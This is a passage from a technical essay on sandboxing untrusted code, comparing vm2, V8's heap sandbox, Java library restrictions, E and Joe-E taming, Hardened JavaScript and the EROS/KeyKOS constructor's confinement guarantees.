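vm2 made a similar attempt in JavaScript, for Node.js, a runtime that lets JavaScript programs run outside a browser. It puts proxies between the untrusted program and the host. A proxy is an object that stands in for another and intercepts every use of it, so that vm2 can decide what to let through.

In May 2023, *Critical Vulnerability in vm2 Sandbox Library*, an alert from Singapore's cyber security agency (CSA), reported a sandbox escape with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Patrik Simek, who had started vm2 nine years earlier, discontinued it soon afterwards. He blamed "the growing complexity of Node" and said one escape was so complicated that fixing it seemed impossible.

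The vm2 project later resumed, and more escapes followed. CSO Online's *13 new critical holes in JavaScript sandbox allow execution of arbitrary code* (2026) reported thirteen critical vulnerabilities in May 2026. One of them, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026), allowed a program to run any command on the host, but only with version 25 of Node, so the escape depended on the platform as well as on vm2's own code. In September 2026, OffSeq, a threat-intelligence service, described another critical flaw in the code that decides which outside modules a program may load.

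vm2's maintainers now warn that people will probably find new bypasses and that the library should not be anyone's only defence. They attribute the difficulty to the number of ways in which a JavaScript program can get from one object to another, for example through error objects or constructors. They also caution users that each additional module makes the sandbox more fragile.

vm2 shows how misleading it can be to count only the code that people call the sandbox. The proxy layer is tiny compared with Node and the V8 engine underneath, but it works only if its authors have anticipated every path through both. Anyone who adopts it because it looks small still has the whole of Node in the TCB, and has added another thing that can go wrong.

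### Why V8 has a second barrier

V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, is a harder test of the size argument because so many people examine it. V8's developers report that every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer, the process that displays web pages, and that 60% of the vulnerabilities were in V8.

Most of these were not ordinary memory errors, such as a forgotten length check. V8's developers illustrate the difference with an imaginary function that replaces some of the numbers in an array with words. It converts each entry to a number, decides whether to replace it, and writes the result back. JavaScript lets a program define how its objects convert to numbers, so the conversion may run the attacker's code. If that code shortens the array, the function can then write past the new end. A programmer could easily leave out the bounds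 check before the write because the function has just read the same entry. An optimising compiler could make the same mistake if its model of the conversion omitted this side effect.

Roughly half the bugs that people had exploited in V8 affected one of its compilers. The others were in the runtime functions, interpreter, garbage collector and parser. Disabling the JIT compilers would therefore leave about half of these bugs. Doing that and rewriting the rest of V8 in a memory-safe language might solve the problem, but V8's developers estimate that demanding computations would take 1.5 to 10 times as long, or more.

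V8's developers decided to assume that attackers will corrupt the heap, and they built the heap sandbox to stop the damage from spreading. The sandbox uses lookup tables and replaces ordinary pointers with offsets that cannot lead outside a reserved region. It slows typical workloads by about 1% or less. According to its current documentation, the developers test it against an attacker who can already change any memory inside the region.

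The documentation also assumes that this attacker can read memory outside the region, for example through hardware side channels. The barrier is meant only to prevent corruption of that memory. It could stop a hostile tax program from taking over the host process, but it is not designed to keep the host's saved passwords secret.

The heap sandbox adds code to V8 but shrinks the TCB for the host process, so a project can grow while its TCB shrinks. OffensiveCon's *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (2024) explains that an attacker in Chrome typically needs a bug in V8, another in the heap sandbox and a third in the sandbox around the renderer process. If two barriers each had a 39% chance of containing a way out, like the small runtime in the table, both would fail about 15% of the time, provided that their bugs were independent.

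It is less clear how strong the new barrier is. The 2024 presentation called the difficulty of attacking it the "key question". V8's developers were encouraged that nearly all the barrier's early bugs were simple ones, such as missing bounds checks, which existing tools can prevent. Cloudflare's *Safe in the sandbox* describes how the company uses the V8 sandbox as one of several layers in Workers, its service for running customers' programs.

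### Three kinds of failure

The four records involve three kinds of failure. A memory error lets a program access memory that the language should have protected. A logic error makes a check or rule give the wrong result. An overly permissive library works as designed but provides access that the sandboxed program shouldn't have. One kind of failure can cause another, as when a logic error in V8's compiler leads to memory corruption.

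| Record | Main kind of failure | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Java exploits, 2003–2013 | Logic errors and over-generous libraries, with type confusion in 4 of 61 | Standard library classes with full permissions |
| pysandbox, 2010–2013 | Over-generous libraries | Debugging features, error messages and built-in functions |
| vm2, 2023–2026 | Logic errors | The proxy layer and the rules for loading modules |
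| V8, 2021–2023 | Memory errors, mostly caused by logic errors | The compilers in about half of cases, and the rest of the engine |

The size of the safety TCB matters mainly for V8. In the other three cases, most attackers escaped by using functions the runtime provided, without corrupting the process's memory. They could still have escaped from a small, perfectly memory-safe engine if it had included Java's old library or Python's debugging features. Programmers can try to hide such functions, a technique called taming, but pysandbox and vm2 used roughly this approach from inside the language, and attackers still escaped.

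### Objections to judging a runtime by its size

One objection is that a large engine with years of testing may be safer than a small new one because, in the formula's terms, far fewer of its bugs survive. There is some evidence for this from V8's developers, who believe that the kind of bug in their imaginary array function has mostly disappeared from real engines. They credit better fuzzers (programs that generate test inputs), greater awareness among developers and attention from researchers. Few small engines get nearly as much scrutiny.

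The 60% figure doesn't refute this, because attackers choose Chrome partly for its many users. A small engine with no known exploits may have few bugs, or just few people looking for them. So we can't tell from the record whether V8 or a small engine such as QuickJS has more undiscovered sandbox escapes. The record does show that heavy testing hasn't made V8 reliable enough for its own developers to depend on it alone.

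Testing also helps only if the host installs the fixes. When Simek discontinued vm2, he recommended isolated-vm, a library that gives untrusted code a separate V8 heap. By 2026, vm2's maintainers described isolated-vm as in maintenance mode and requiring manual updates to V8. A host that relies on an old copy of a well-tested engine still has to trust all of the engine's code, including its published bugs.

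Another objection is that the choice of programming language may matter more than the amount of code. A million lines of Rust could well contain fewer memory errors than 100,000 lines of C. This is plausible for interpreters and hand-written library functions, and so for perhaps half of V8's exploited bugs. A memory-safe language doesn't help much with a JIT compiler, which can be free of memory errors itself and still generate machine code that reads the wrong address. The abstract of *The V8 Sandbox*, a later talk at the Programming Conference (2025), repeats that memory-safe languages are unlikely to solve V8's problem on their own.

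Wasmtime, a recent example, is written mostly in Rust and runs WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that compilers can produce from many languages. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (October 2026) reported two critical flaws in Cranelift, Wasmtime's compiler, neither of which Rust had prevented. One affected only ARM64 processors, which suggests that each additional type of processor a compiler supports creates another opportunity for mistakes.

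A smaller runtime can also be easier to make memory-safe. In an exchange quoted in *Sandboxing Python* (Stinner, 2012), a correspondent argued that the sandbox in PyPy, an alternative Python runtime, left very little code to review compared with CPython. PyPy's developers wrote it in a higher-level language than C, so crashes were also harder to find. Stinner agreed that the design looked better. It would be hard to say how much of the advantage came from having less code to review and how much from the language.

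The early history of .NET is harder to reconcile with the size argument. Paul and Evans counted 52 major vulnerabilities in Java platforms up to December 2005 and none in .NET, which Microsoft had released in January 2002. Both platforms had large TCBs and did similar jobs. Their bytecode verifiers were also about the same length, with 4,077 lines in Sun's and roughly 4,300 in .NET's, but researchers had found 13 vulnerabilities in Java verifiers and none in .NET's.

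Paul and Evans suggest that .NET was better designed and point to differences in complexity. One Java instruction, `invokespecial`, serves three purposes, since it can call a function of a parent class, call a private function or initialise an object. Sun's verifier needed 260 lines of code to check it, and a bug in that check in 2001 affected many versions of Java. The .NET verifier and compiler together handled both of its main call instructions in about 200 lines. But .NET also needed about 250 extra lines for a feature that lets one function call replace another on the stack.

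Differences in exposure may explain more of the gap than Paul and Evans allow. They reject the idea that attackers ignored .NET, because Microsoft distributed it through Windows updates to a huge number of computers. But browsers of the period routinely ran Java applets from unfamiliar websites. Although .NET was widely installed, far fewer sites offered .NET programs that way. Java had also been out for six more years, which gave people more time to find bugs. The comparison shows that two runtimes of similar size can have very different records, but it doesn't establish that .NET was safer.

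The Java verifier also shows how unevenly vulnerabilities can be distributed within one system. It accounted for a quarter of the 52 vulnerabilities that Paul and Evans counted, but its roughly 5,000 lines were less than 2% of the trusted code in Appel and Wang's count of a slightly earlier Java. The two counts don't cover exactly the same code, since some of the vulnerabilities were in Microsoft's and Netscape's versions, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The verifier handles every instruction an attacker writes, and its rules are intricate, so its exposure and complexity probably mattered more than its length.

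### Measuring the link between size and vulnerabilities

A direct test would compare many runtimes of different sizes, with equal effort put into attacking each. Nobody appears to have done this. Existing studies mostly examine which files in one large program have had vulnerabilities.

*Is Complexity Really the Enemy of Software Security?* (Shin and Williams, 2008) compared nine measures of complexity in vulnerable and non-vulnerable code from Mozilla's JavaScript engine. Code that the measures marked as risky often contained vulnerabilities, but the measures missed many vulnerable parts. An auditor who read only the most complex functions would therefore overlook many vulnerabilities. The study covers only one engine, so it can't show whether a simpler engine would have been safer overall.

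Measures of complexity also tend to rise with code length, because a long function usually has more branches than a short one. A study that finds a link with complexity may therefore partly be measuring size. The width of an interface is even harder to separate from size, because a library with more public functions normally needs more code. The Java, Python and vm2 records suggest that width matters a great deal, but they are case histories of sandboxes that failed, and there is no matching set of successful ones to compare them with.

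Counts of known vulnerabilities also depend on who is looking for them. Paul and Evans note that one researcher reported ten vulnerabilities in Microsoft's version of Java in November 2002. That increase didn't mean the code had suddenly become worse. Popular programs attract more researchers and offer larger rewards for finding flaws. They also tend to be large, so a simple correlation between size and known vulnerabilities would probably exaggerate the effect of size.

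Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) avoided some of these difficulties in *The Jury Is In* by asking what critical vulnerabilities in Linux would have let an attacker do if the system had used a microkernel, a very small kernel that runs drivers and file systems as separate processes. They concluded that a design based on a formally verified microkernel would have eliminated 40% of the vulnerabilities and made almost all the others less than critical. Because the bugs are the same in both designs, the popularity of Linux doesn't bias the comparison in the usual way. But the results are the researchers' judgements about a hypothetical system, and Heiser had long worked on microkernels. The study also leaves out any new bugs that the alternative design might introduce. It estimates the effect of reducing how much of a system has to be trusted, which a designer can do by moving boundaries without deleting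 any code.

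## How standard libraries hand out access

The escapes from Java, pysandbox and vm2 mostly went through functions that the runtime provided. Even with every bug fixed, a Java program could still read any file its host can, because the standard library opens files for any code that asks. Here is a version of the tax program with that problem and one other:

```java
public class TaxProgram {
    public static String lastStatement;

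    public static long taxDue() throws IOException {
        InputStream in = new FileInputStream("statement.csv");
        lastStatement = new String(in.readAllBytes());
        return calculate(lastStatement);
    }
}
```

The constructor `FileInputStream` takes a name and returns an open file. The tax program can call it without receiving anything from the host, and could pass it the name of the user's password file. Static methods such as `Files.readString` give the same kind of access, since a program can call them without holding any object.

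The variable `lastStatement` leaks differently. It is static, meaning that it belongs to the class as a whole, so any code in the process that can name the class can read it. If two people's tax calculations run in one runtime, the second can read the first person's bank statement. Passing the file in explicitly removes the need for both features:

```java
public class TaxProgram {
    public long taxDue(InputStream statement) throws IOException {
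        String text = new String(statement.readAllBytes());
        return calculate(text);
    }
}
```

The host now opens the file and passes the open stream to the program, which keeps no copy of the text after the function returns. A dishonest author can still call `FileInputStream`. But if legitimate programs no longer need that constructor or any shared variables, the sandbox can forbid both in all programs.

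Java's own library contains shared variables too. Miller's doctoral thesis *Robust Composition* (2006) gives the example of two classes that communicate through the standard input and output variables in Java's `System` class, though nobody has connected them.

### Three ways to restrict Java's library

Java's first sandbox gave applets no access to files and let them connect only to the site they came from. Developers complained that they could not write useful programs under those rules. *Extensible Security Architectures for Java* (Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues, 1997) compared three ways of granting access more selectively: stack inspection, name-space control and capabilities.

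In stack inspection, Java's Security Manager checks a request by searching the call stack. Early versions had trouble telling an applet's own request from one the library safely made for it, and relied on hard-coded counts of the calls between the applet and the check. In 1997, Netscape and Microsoft replaced these counts with explicit privileges. When a trusted function enables a privilege, the runtime attaches it to the function's stack entry, so the privilege disappears when the function returns.

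Before opening a file, the library searches the stack from the newest call to the oldest. It allows the request if it first finds an entry with the privilege enabled, and refuses if it first finds code that isn't allowed the privilege. If an attacker tricks trusted code into calling hostile code while a privilege is enabled, the library finds the hostile code first and refuses. If the search found neither, Netscape's version refused the request, while Microsoft's allowed it, making development easier but less safe.

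Each sensitive function must include an access check, and an attacker can exploit any function that lacks one, as with the caller-sensitive functions that Holzinger and colleagues studied.

Name-space control determines which class, if any, each class name in a program refers to. When an applet refers to the class `File`, the runtime can supply the real class, report that no such class exists, or substitute a compatible one that opens files only in a single folder. Wallach and colleagues built this for Internet Explorer 3.0 in 4,500 lines of Java, most of them for the user interface. They had to replace every class that could open a file, not just `File`. They also warned that reflection might defeat the method entirely.

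In the capability style, a program gets only the references that others hand to it, and the host can wrap one capability in another. In an example from Wallach and colleagues, an object called `SubFS` holds a reference to the whole file system but adds a fixed folder name to the front of every request. Code that receives only the `SubFS` can read only that folder, as long as `SubFS` correctly handles paths containing `..`.

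| | Stack inspection | Name-space control | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the decision | At each sensitive call | When the program links to a class | When somebody passes a reference |
| Existing applets | Run unchanged | Run unchanged | Need a new library |
| Cost while running | A search of the stack | None, apart from any wrappers | None, apart from any wrappers |
| Withdrawing access | Automatic when the function returns | Impossible once the program has the class | Requires a wrapper that the host can switch off |
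| Passing access to another program | Only to code that may have the privilege itself | Sometimes possible through a shared parent class | Possible wherever two programs can exchange references |

In an unmodified capability system, a program that receives a file from the host can hand it to another program without asking. Wallach and colleagues called this the system's "fundamental flaw". Miller and Shapiro reply in *Paradigm Regained* that such criticisms consider only how references are arranged and ignore what the objects do. For example, a wrapper can refuse requests or stop working on command. The host can also avoid connecting the two programs.

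That last remedy is hard to apply in ordinary Java, because any two programs that can name the same mutable static variable can already communicate through it. A capability system built on Java therefore has to remove these shared variables as well as constructors that open files. Wallach and colleagues recommended combining the three methods but left designing a hybrid to future research.

All three keep the untrusted code in the host's process for speed. On a Windows PC of the time, Wallach and colleagues measured 0.2 microseconds for a call within one process and 230 microseconds for a call between processes. They also found that Java programs crossed between trusted and untrusted code about 30,000 times per second of processor time, so putting a process boundary at each crossing would have made the programs seven to nine times slower. These figures are old, and a sensible designer would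 group the calls together. The figures also matter little for the tax program, which needs only a few crossings because it reads one file and returns one number.

### E and taming

E is a programming language for secure distributed computing. Mark Miller, Dan Bornstein and others created it at the company Electric Communities in 1997, according to *Two E language implementations*. The project included a Java library called ELib, which enforced capability rules between processes but could not fix Java's security problems within a process. Spoon (2000), *implementing sandboxes with capabilities*, quotes the project's summary: "how can we take away holes by adding a library?"

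The developers therefore designed a small core language, Kernel-E, to sit between untrusted programs and Java, and wrote a virtual machine for it that ran on Java. Because the untrusted programs were written in E, Java's rules no longer determined what they could do.

E programs needed windows, files and network connections, and Java already had libraries for all of these. In *What's needed to support multiple, disjoint ObjectMemories?*, a message to developers of the Smalltalk system Squeak, Miller (2003) explained that E could succeed only by inheriting a large amount of library code, and that this code had to appear to E programs as if it had followed capability rules from the start. Miller's group called this process taming. It means deciding which of a library's classes and functions an untrusted program may use, hiding the rest, and wrapping functions that are useful but grant too much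 access.

Miller called taming the most "accident prone" part of creating E and the part that most endangered its security. Taming worked well enough to keep using, and the only better alternative Miller knew of was to find the money to start again from scratch. Libraries written in a good modular style could often be tamed, but the group spent a long time taming others that it would have done better to rewrite.

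The Squeak developers had reached a similar conclusion. Lex Spoon had built Islands, a capability sandbox for Squeak, with only small changes to the virtual machine. Most of the work went into the libraries and the language's basic objects. For instance, Spoon had to make constants unchangeable so that one program could not alter the value of pi for the others. In *Proposal* (2003), Spoon concluded that all the remaining difficulty was in the libraries and that changing the virtual machine would not help much. The choices were to modify Squeak's libraries, write new ones or switch to those of another language.

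Spoon was more optimistic than Miller about modifying standard libraries. Most Smalltalk code doesn't matter for security because it only passes messages among its own objects. The dangerous operations are mostly in the primitives, the built-in functions implemented by the virtual machine. But Spoon also found capability programming less convenient than it had first seemed, because it is hard to write code when most of the objects it handles might return false information, even about their own names.

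### The DarpaBrowser review

The DarpaBrowser was a web browser written in E to show that the approach worked. Its renderer, the component that turns a web page into a picture on the screen, could be a potentially malicious plug-in. The browser ran under CapDesk, a desktop program that gives an application access to a file when the user selects that file, for example by double-clicking on it.

David Wagner and Dean Tribble reviewed the design in *A Security Analysis of the Combex DarpaBrowser Architecture* (2002). They found "many vulnerabilities", as Miller's thesis acknowledges. As part of the review, they checked E's taming database, the list of Java functions that E programs could call. Mettler, Wagner and Close report in *Joe-E* (2010) that this check found a number of functions that broke capability rules and that E's developers had allowed by accident. Miller recommended the review's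 section on taming to the Squeak developers, to instil "the proper level of terror" about how hard taming is.

These mistakes are informative because specialists in capability security made them while working on a project to confine hostile code. The browser was a proof of concept, though, and the review was meant to find its faults. A list that thousands of people had used and attacked for years might have had fewer errors.

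Taming shrinks the capability TCB but leaves the JVM in the safety TCB. E's virtual machine was a Java program, so a bug in the JVM's garbage collector or JIT compiler could break E's rules as well as Java's. CapDesk also had to be trusted, because it ran with all of the user's authority. Miller notes in his thesis that a flaw in CapDesk would expose the user as badly as a flaw in an ordinary application.

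E may still have made some of the JVM's bugs harder to exploit. A hostile E program could not call untamed native libraries. It also didn't supply its own bytecode, so the attacker probably had little chance to use bugs in Java's verifier.

### Joe-E

Joe-E is a subset of Java. A checker rejects any source file that breaks Joe-E's additional rules. The checker doesn't alter the program, so existing Java compilers, debuggers and virtual machines still work.

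| Rule | Leak that it closes |
|---|---|
| Static variables are constant and hold only unchangeable data | Programs sharing data or references through a global variable |
| No native functions | C code that ignores Java's rules |
| No use of reflection to get past `private` | Reading another object's private variables |
| Exceptions (Java's error reports) hold only unchangeable data | A capability escaping inside an exception |
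| No catching of severe errors, and no `finally` blocks | Hostile code running while another object is half-updated |
| No custom finalisers, which run when the garbage collector discards an object | Rescuing an object that its own constructor had rejected |
| Only tamed parts of the standard library | Opening files or connections without a capability |

Several of these leaks are easy to overlook. Suppose Bob's code passes a private capability to Chuck's code, which throws an exception containing it. If Bob's code doesn't catch the exception, it reaches Bob's caller, who can extract the capability, even though nothing in Bob's code shows that this could happen.

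The rule about severe errors guards against a more deliberate attack. A hostile program can use up nearly all the stack and then call another object, which then runs out of space in the middle of an update. Joe-E ensures that none of the program's code runs afterwards, so the program can't exploit the damage.

To tame the class `File`, for example, Mettler and colleagues hid the constructor that turns any name into a file. They also hid `getParentFile`, because a program with one file could use it to climb to the top of the disk. Another constructor takes a folder and the name of something inside it. If the folder is `null`, Java's value for "no object", this constructor treats the name as a full path and can reach any file. Joe-E's library therefore provides a wrapper that first checks for `null`.

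Joe-E's checker works on source code because Joe-E depends on some prohibitions that Java compilers enforce but the bytecode verifier doesn't. For ordinary Java, the verifier keeps the compiler out of the TCB. But it doesn't recheck Joe-E's rules, so anyone who relies on them also has to trust the compiler.

In return, reviewers can establish much more from a small amount of code. Mettler and colleagues give the example of a log whose only public function adds an entry. To confirm that nobody can delete entries, a reviewer would have to read the entire application in Java, because any part of it might use reflection or native code, but only the log's class in Joe-E. In another example, a reviewer can read two short classes to confirm that players of an online game cannot create money from nothing.

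Joe-E can also close the first leak on Lampson's list, in which a service remembers a customer's data for its owner to collect later. Mettler and colleagues describe an image decoder that takes an array of bytes and returns a picture. The decoder's type requires it to be unchangeable, and the checker enforces this, so the decoder can't retain anything between calls. A malicious decoder can do nothing worse to the user's data than return the wrong picture. A tax program with the same kind of interface could do no worse than return the wrong amount, at least through ordinary calls.

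Untrusted Joe-E code could still use up memory or processor time, or never finish, because Joe-E places no limits on computation. That leaves open the covert channels that depend on system load. If an application mixes Joe-E with unrestricted Java, the Java part stays in the trusted computing base and needs as much review as before. Mettler and colleagues used Joe-E in Waterken, a web server that can use a single JVM to host applications from people who don't trust one another. But they called the difficulty of taming "a substantial weakness in our approach". They had been more cautious than E's developers, but thought they might also have allowed something they shouldn't have.

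### From Caja to Hardened JavaScript

PLDB, a database of programming languages, lists Joe-E as an influence on ADsafe and Caja, two subsets of JavaScript. Google developed Caja so that a web page could include other people's scripts without giving those scripts control of the page. Caja rewrote each script so that it could use only the objects the page gave it. Google ended the project in 2021 and advised people to stop using it, because it had known vulnerabilities and nobody was keeping it up to date with web security research.

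Hardened JavaScript follows the same principles but mostly does without the rewriting. The host first calls a function named `lockdown`, which removes every built-in feature that is not on an approved list and freezes the rest. Freezing is necessary because a JavaScript program can normally replace the built-in functions that all other code in the same environment uses. A hostile program could, for example, replace the function that adds items to a list and so see everything the host adds. The host then runs each program in a compartment with its own set of global variables. (In Hardened JavaScript, the word means a boundary inside the engine, not one enforced from outside.)

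JavaScript is easier to tame than Java in one important respect, because its core language has no functions for files or networks. The browser or Node supplies those, and a host can leave them out of the compartment, so the approved list mainly covers objects such as arrays, dates and text. Java's standard library includes both file access and list sorting, so somebody has to separate them class by class.

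The cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask has used Hardened JavaScript to confine plug-ins, and Agoric, which develops software for financial contracts, has used it to keep contracts apart. Supporters also see it as a defence against malicious code in packages, the ready-made components that JavaScript programs download in large numbers. In the event-stream incident, an attacker added code for stealing cryptocurrency to a popular package. Agoric's Kate Sills gave a 2018 talk about it entitled *POLA Would Have Prevented the Event-Stream Incident*. POLA is the principle of least authority, under which each component gets only the access it needs.

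A wallet's owner still has to trust the JavaScript engine, because a program in a compartment can still try to trigger a compiler bug.

### Taming a library or writing a new one

Taming breaks existing programs. Mettler and colleagues expected most existing Java code to fail Joe-E's checks, and intended the language for new code. They expected only a relatively small fraction of the classes in a typical Java library to pass. This is compatible with Spoon's view that most library code is harmless, because harmless code can also fail the checks. For example, a sorting function that uses a `finally` block gives no access to files, but Joe-E rejects it. Hardened JavaScript is less strict, but it still breaks programs that modify the built-in objects.

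Miller's thesis points out that taming can limit what an old module receives from outside but can't divide up access inside it. If a tamed graphics library needs to read font files, every function in it can read them.

Updates create further work. The release notes for *Joe-E* describe a fix for a soundness problem that would have arisen with Java 1.6 and a new version of the taming database. Without the fix, the checker's guarantees could have failed. An update can also stop a sandbox from working at all. The J-Kernel, a research system that divided Java programs into protected domains, relied on hiding dangerous system classes by name. Java 1.2 made this impossible, and according to Miller's thesis the J-Kernel no longer runs.

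How much review a standard library needs depends on whether its functions are blocked or available by default. Joe-E permits only the functions on its list, so a function that is new in Java stays unavailable until somebody approves it. Pysandbox hid the features known to be dangerous, which left new ones available until somebody noticed the danger. An approved list is much safer, but its old entries still need rechecking. As the dangerous `File` constructor shows, a small change in how a safe function treats one unusual argument can let code escape its confinement.

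A new library takes more work at the start, because somebody has to design, write and test it, and programmers have to learn it. After that, its maintainers decide when it changes, and they can design each function around the access it should give. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on how much of the old library people need. E's developers wanted to write complete desktop applications and did not have the money to replace all of Java's libraries. The tax program needs only arithmetic, dates and text. For a program like that, writing a small library is probably less work than taming the 650,000 lines of `java.base`.

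## How the EROS kernel confines a program

A capability kernel starts each program with no access and adds only what somebody chooses to give it, whereas taming starts with a library that gives out too much access and removes some of it. EROS, the Extremely Reliable Operating System, is a capability kernel that dates from 1991. It includes a component called the constructor, which lets users check, before they run a program and without seeing its code, whether the program could leak their data.

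*Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986) describes how KeyKOS, EROS's commercial predecessor, keeps information within fixed boundaries. KeyKOS lets programs copy capabilities freely but controls which programs can reach one another. The paper reports that many people had concluded that capability systems could not confine information, because programs can pass their capabilities on. Miller and colleagues list that belief as one of three common myths about capability systems.

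### Pages, nodes and capabilities

EROS builds everything, including files, processes and memory maps, from two kinds of object. A page holds 4 kilobytes of data, and a node holds 32 capabilities. A ten-kilobyte bank statement, for example, takes up three pages and a node that points to them.

Shapiro and Adams (2002), in *Design Evolution of the EROS Single-Level Store*, describe a capability as consisting mainly of an object's type, unique identifier and a set of permissions. The kernel keeps capabilities in nodes, and programs can write data only to pages. Only the kernel can read or change the bits that make up a capability. Even if a program guessed those bits and wrote them into a page, the kernel would treat them as ordinary data. Programs refer to their capabilities by slot number, much as a Unix process refers to its open files by descriptor.

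When the system issues a capability, it also records in it how many times the object's storage has been reused. If the system deletes a page and reuses the space, the count in the old capability no longer matches the current count, and the kernel rejects the capability. An attacker could try to defeat this by forcing the system to reuse one page until the counter returned to its old value. Hardy's *Computer security system*, the patent behind KeyKOS, calculates that this would take at least fifteen days of constant disk activity. The kernel would take the page out of use before the counter wrapped around.

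A program can affect things outside its own memory only by invoking a capability, which it does by giving the kernel a slot number and a message. If the capability refers to a page or a node, the kernel carries out the request itself. If it refers to another process, the kernel delivers the message. In KeyKOS, a message contains a number, up to 4,096 bytes of data and up to four capabilities. When the sender wants a reply, the kernel adds a capability that works only once. The receiver doesn't learn who sent the message and gains none of the sender's other permissions.

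A process can also read and write the pages in its memory map, but putting a page there requires a capability to it. EROS has no equivalent of the Unix call `open()`, which any program can use with any file name. As Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues (1992), in *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, put it, if A has no key for B, then A cannot communicate with B. ("Key" is the KeyKOS word for a capability.)

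A program also needs a capability to get storage, since it can't take memory from a common pool. The capability is to a space bank, a service that supplies pages and nodes up to a limit. In KeyKOS, a department that had bought a megabyte received a bank with 256 pages. Banks can have smaller banks beneath them, and destroying a bank destroys everything allocated from it. A user can create a small bank for the tax program and destroy the bank afterwards, so that nothing the program wrote survives.

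EROS has no file system. Instead, the kernel saves the whole state of the machine to disk every few minutes, including running processes and their capabilities, and restores it after a crash. Omitting a file system makes EROS smaller. Shapiro and Adams count 103,712 lines in EROS, including essential programs outside the kernel. Linux 2.4 had 383,698, of which 283,956 supported file systems and file mapping. Neither count includes drivers or networking code.

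### From KeyKOS to Coyotos

Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, began work on KeyKOS in 1975. Its customers didn't trust one another, and Tymshare needed to keep their data apart, bill them accurately and run around the clock. KeyKOS began supporting production applications in January 1983. Several machines ran for more than three years without a logical interruption, even when the power failed. At a trade show in 1990, the developers pulled the plug on request, and the system resumed work within 30 seconds of getting power back.

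EROS began as a new implementation of the published KeyKOS design. *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel* (Shapiro, Farber and Smith, 1996) reports that it needed less than 64 kilobytes of privileged code. EROS never had the commercial use that KeyKOS had, and in 2002 it was still not running application code. The evidence that people can do real work on such a system therefore comes mostly from KeyKOS.

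CapROS continues EROS under Charles Landau, who had also worked on KeyKOS. Shapiro's group designed another successor, Coyotos, with formal verification in mind. *Toward a Verified, Secure, General-Purpose Microkernel* (Shapiro, Northup and colleagues, 2004) describes this aim. The first kernel to reach that goal was seL4, which comes from a different family of kernels.

### The constructor, step by step

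KeyKOS calls its version of the constructor a factory. Suppose that the author of the tax program wants to sell it without letting customers copy the code, and that a customer wants to use it without letting the author see a bank statement. The constructor protects both of them:

1. The author asks a trusted system service for a new, empty constructor.
2. The author installs the tax program in it, along with any capabilities that each copy should have at the start.
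3. The constructor checks whether any of these capabilities could carry information out. KeyKOS calls such a capability a hole.
4. The author gives the user a capability to the constructor. It lets the user order copies of the program but not read or change it.
5. The user's host program confirms that the constructor is genuine and asks whether the copies would have any holes the user hasn't approved.
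6. If they wouldn't, the host orders a copy and supplies a space bank and some processor time. The constructor builds a new process from the user's own storage.
7. The host gives the process a read-only capability to the bank statement and receives the tax due.

The program doesn't get the bank statement until step 7, so the user can refuse at step 5 without risking anything. In KeyKOS, the user checks a suspect factory by passing it to a factory of their own. Hardy's patent describes a "hole comparator", which determines whether a factory's products could use any capability outside an approved set, directly or through something else they hold.

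The table shows how this applies to capabilities that the author might install.

| Capability | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A number, such as this year's tax-free allowance | Safe | It refers to no object |
| Fully read-only access to a table of tax rates | Safe | Information can only come in |
| Ordinary read access to a node that holds a writable page | Hole | The program could fetch the writable page and store the statement there |
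| A writable page that belongs to the author | Hole | The author could read it later |
| The author's space bank | Hole | The author would control any page the program took from it |
| A process that the author runs | Hole | The program could send it a message |
| A constructor for a date library, with no holes | Safe | Its products have no way out either |
| A network connection for looking up exchange rates | Hole | The program could send anything over it |

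The difference between the second and third rows led the KeyKOS designers to invent the "sense" capability. Permission to read a node normally includes permission to fetch the capabilities inside it, and some of those may allow writing. A sense capability weakens whatever a program fetches through it. The program gets read-only access to a writable page and a sense capability to another node, so the restriction also covers everything it fetches from that node. EROS uses the same idea but calls them weak capabilities.

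Checking the program's initial capabilities is enough because the program can get others in only three ways. It can create new objects from the user's space bank, fetch capabilities through those it already has, or receive them from the user. The constructor has already checked where the initial capabilities lead. None of these sources gives the program a way to reach its author unless the user allows it.

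This closes most of the leaks on Lampson's list. Each user has a separate copy of the program, so it can't store one user's data and reveal it when the author calls it later. It can't write to the author's files or processes, and it can't lock the tax table because it has read-only access. The program can still leak data through its load on the machine.

The verdict depends only on what a program could do, so an honest tax program that looks up exchange rates gets the same result as one that steals bank statements. The user can approve the network connection as an exception, but then has to trust whatever is at the other end. A better solution would be for the host to download the exchange rates and pass them to the program as data.

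### What the verdict depends on

| Trusted part | What could happen if it failed |
|---|---|
| Hardware | A process could read memory outside its map |
| Kernel | A program could use a capability it doesn't have |
| Space bank | The tax program and its author could receive the same page |
| Constructor, and the service that creates constructors | A hole could go unreported |
| Service that creates processes | Somebody else could keep control of the new process |
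| Code behind any hole the user approves | It could forward the bank statement |
| Host program | It could hand over a network connection along with the statement |

This list does not include the tax program, its author or any language runtime inside the tax program's process. Rajunas and colleagues put the trusted code in KeyKOS at 50,000 lines, half of it in the kernel, which is written in assembler. The total includes the code that logs users in. It is about a fifth of Appel and Wang's count for Hotspot, though a line of assembler usually does less than a line of C++ or Java.

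The constructor must also confirm that the user's space bank is genuine. Otherwise, a user could supply a counterfeit bank that kept access to its pages, and use it to read the author's program. Shapiro (2006) acknowledged in a mailing-list debate that this check uses the same mechanism as a copy-protection system that tests whether it is communicating with an approved device driver. The check lets strangers cooperate safely, but it could also help publishers control what people do with their own computers.

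### Shapiro and Weber's proof

This confinement depends on the constructor classifying capabilities correctly. Brunswick (2005) was sceptical about the classification in *confinement with endogenous verification*, a message to developers discussing EROS, and asked, "does it actually prove what it purports to?"

Shapiro and Weber had addressed this question in *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism* (2000). Their mathematical model of a capability system contains processes, storage objects and a record of the capabilities that each one holds. It also has rules for what each operation does, such as reading data, writing data, copying a capability or creating an object. The central result concerns two sets of objects:

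objects a program actually alters ⊆ objects it could alter, as calculated from the initial capabilities

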